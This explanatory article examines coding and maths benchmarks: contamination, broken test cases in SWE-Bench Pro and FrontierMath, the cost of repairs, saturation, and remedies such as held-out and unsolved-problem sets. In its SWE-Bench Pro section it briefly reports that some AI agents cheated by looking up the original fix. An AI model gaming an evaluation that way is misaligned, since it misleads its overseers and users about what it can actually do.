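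*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar check on a different set of coding tasks, where the models' successful solutions looked quite unlike the originals. This is reassuring but does not rule out contamination, because a model can reproduce a memorized fix in different code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes asking for the same solution in several separate sessions, since a model's answers should vary unless it has memorized the solution. Repeated answers are not conclusive, though, because a very simple task may have only one natural solution.

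All these methods are substitutes for searching the training data, which outsiders can do for Ai2's Olmo models but not for GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Anthropic has screened the SWE-bench tests itself and excluded from its main scores the problems that its model seemed to have memorised. This is better than including them, but readers have to trust the company's judgement of its own model.

### SWE-Bench Pro's eight months

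OpenAI's suggested replacement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), came from Scale AI and has 1,865 tasks. Scale published 731 of them, drawn from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Another 276 come from start-ups' private code, which Scale cannot legally release. Scale kept the other 858 secret to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

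When OpenAI ran its memory test on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a whole fix. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' success rate on the public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI also audited this benchmark, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

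Some of the tests were too strict, and some instructions were misleading or omitted requirements that the tests checked. In an example reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instruction specified one space but the hidden test required two. Other tests were too lenient and let unfinished work pass.

A model that scored 80.3 per cent solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. Only about 512 were sound, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Lenient tests could explain many of those passes, since the engineers thought that the tests for about 69 tasks, or 9.4 per cent, checked too little. Lucky guesses and memorised fixes could explain others. Some agents had also cheated by looking up the original fix.

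OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI stood to gain, because its programming agent with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests used by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When that firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in June, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook one of Anthropic's agents.

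*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. Its author reported the problem to the benchmark's makers but got no reply.

### Why secrecy does not fix bad grading

Contamination and faulty grading can affect the same test, but they distort its scores in different ways.

| Fault | Effect on scores | Does secrecy prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
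| The model has memorised the answer | Too high | Yes, if the answer was never public |
| The test demands something the task does not mention | Too low | No |
| The test checks only part of the work | Too high | No |
| The answer key is wrong | Usually too low | No |

The two faults also make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the task, a model that solves the problem itself will usually fail, while one that remembers the original fix will pass. Repairing the test therefore also reduces the advantage of memorising the fix.

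FrontierMath is the clearest evidence that a secret test can contain many errors. Epoch AI first estimated that 7 per cent of the problems contained errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people checked the results, the figure rose to 42 per cent.

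Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that every model scored higher on the corrected version, but the ranking hardly changed. Wrong answer keys seem to have lowered all the models' scores about equally. Memorised answers are more likely to change a ranking, because some models remember more than others.

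Claude Fable 5 solved 87 per cent of the corrected main set and 88 per cent of Tier 4, the hardest part. Eight months earlier, GPT-5 Pro had solved 17 per cent of Tier 4 over two runs. The audit's corrections therefore came just as the test was ceasing to distinguish between the best models.

Errors often come to light this late because a wrong answer key makes no difference while no model can solve the problem. Better models also help find the errors, as they did in OpenAI's and Epoch's audits. Publishing a test lets outsiders look for errors too, but someone still has to correct them.

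### The price of repairing a test

Scale eventually repaired SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The changes affected two thirds of the public tasks, far more than OpenAI had estimated were broken, but many of the repairs were small, and for 223 tasks only the grading files changed.

The team used AI agents to look for faults and 23 engineers to judge the agents' findings. After rewriting an instruction, the team asked a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the correct fix, to solve the task from the new text alone. They accepted the rewrite only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

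The engineers spent 404 hours on the repairs. At the $95 an hour that Mercor pays its contractors on average, that would cost about $38,000, not counting the team's own time or the computing. A university could afford that, and it is much less than the roughly $833,000 it would cost to write 731 new tasks at the $1,140 each estimated earlier.

But Claude Opus 5 already solves 99.4 per cent of the repaired tasks. It failed about four of the 642, and Claude Fable 5.1, in second place, failed about six, a difference far too small to show which model is better. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent, but each of those tasks changes a model's score by about two percentage points. The full set remains useful for comparing cheaper models, which score between 87 and 95 per cent.

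The repairs also leave contamination in place. The team cut off the agents' internet access and removed each project's later history, but all 642 tasks come from public code, and the team could not remove whatever a model had learned from that code in training.

### Four remedies

Benchmark makers have several ways to keep a test valid for longer, and they give up different things in return.

| Remedy | What the public can still see | What needs steady money |
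|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Scores and a few sample tasks | Independent testing of each new model |
| Privately written tasks | Whatever the maker chooses to publish | Experts to write the tasks and often to grade the answers |
| Regular replacement | Old tasks | A supply of new tasks |
| Unsolved problems | The problems | New problems to replace the solved ones |

A held-out set is the simplest safeguard against training on the test. If a model does much better on Scale's 731 public tasks than on its 858 secret ones, its developer has probably trained too closely on the public ones. But the secret tasks come from other projects, so they may just be harder. Outsiders also cannot check secret tasks for errors, and errors in FrontierMath went uncorrected for a year and a half. The secrecy is imperfect too, since testing a closed model requires sending the questions to a company's servers.

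OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, as professionals did for GDPval. This deals with both faults, because the author can write the instruction and the test together, and no earlier solution exists online. It is also expensive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that hard new questions need authors who are near the limit of human ability in their subject and can judge what models will still find difficult.

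Regular replacement keeps more of the test open. SWE-rebench keeps adding issues that programmers have recently raised, and Chen and colleagues took the newer tasks for their comparison from one of its batches. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) recommends regular updates and hidden subsets that change over time, and reports that large test sets are less prone to saturation than small ones. But new issues are limited in number and variety, each batch needs checking, and scores from different batches are not directly comparable. Disguising old tasks, as Chen and colleagues did, may take less work, at least until developers start training on disguised code.

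The last remedy is to ask questions that nobody has answered. FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 unsolved problems at the end of July 2026, and AI had solved three, according to that month's issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Each problem has a verifier, a program that can check proposed solutions. Checking can be much easier than solving. For instance, a program can test whether a large table of numbers has a certain property even if nobody knows how to construct such a table. Epoch retires each problem once a person or a model solves it, so it reports no percentage scores for individual models.

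This prevents contamination at the start, but not every grading fault. *FrontierMath* records that Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their verifiers might miss correct solutions. The format also excludes much of mathematics, because many important results don't produce a simple object to check. Epoch guesses that between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept.

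Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that most of the cost is paying mathematicians. The problems are public, but Epoch helps cover the cost by selling access to the verifiers that check answers. By July, OpenAI was the only buyer.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released in September, is more open. It has 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and anyone can download the code that runs it. Models have to write their answers in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and four other models solved none. Solutions will enter training data as people publish them. Epoch plans to correct for this by comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended, so fewer problems will be usable as more are solved.

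### Why Epoch is not alarmed

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argued in one of its podcasts in May 2026 that people worry too much about saturation. A benchmark that every model passes still shows that models can do that kind of task. Even a test that models pass on its release day settles a question that people could previously judge only by impression. People will also still want to know what new models can do, and anyone who finds a useful task that models fail has the start of a new benchmark.

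Some tests last longer than expected. Experts wrote and cross-checked GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, before developers had models that reason at length. According to Burnham, it took about two years to saturate.

His colleague Tom Adamczewski expects costs to rise but thinks the benefits may keep pace, because knowing what models can do matters more as they become more powerful. If every other test were saturated, the one unsaturated test would be very valuable. Burnham suggested judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. By that measure, even a test that costs millions of dollars looks cheap. Adamczewski also guessed that AI doubles the speed of building tests.

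Epoch makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its own experience is mixed. Adamczewski was building MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code. He meant it to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Burnham advises publishing a few difficult tasks early and seeing how models do before paying for the rest.

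Whether saturation is a problem depends on its cause. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* distinguishes a test that models have mastered from one that can no longer measure differences between them. SWE-Bench Pro V2 seems to be partly both. Its tasks are now mostly fair, so Opus 5's score of 99.4 per cent is good evidence that the model can make well-described repairs to public software, but weaker evidence that it can repair private code it has never seen.

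In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham wrote that the old kind of benchmark, a text-only test that takes experts a few hours and is easy to mark, is finished. New ones can use pictures, take longer, rely on human judges or ask for things that no human can do. To test models with pictures, his team laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40 per cent right.

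Burnham accepts that most of these tests will take more time and money. With human judging, a new model from a small company could no longer get a score within hours of its release. Large companies can pay for their own judges, but a small one that publishes a good model may have to wait for someone else to test it.
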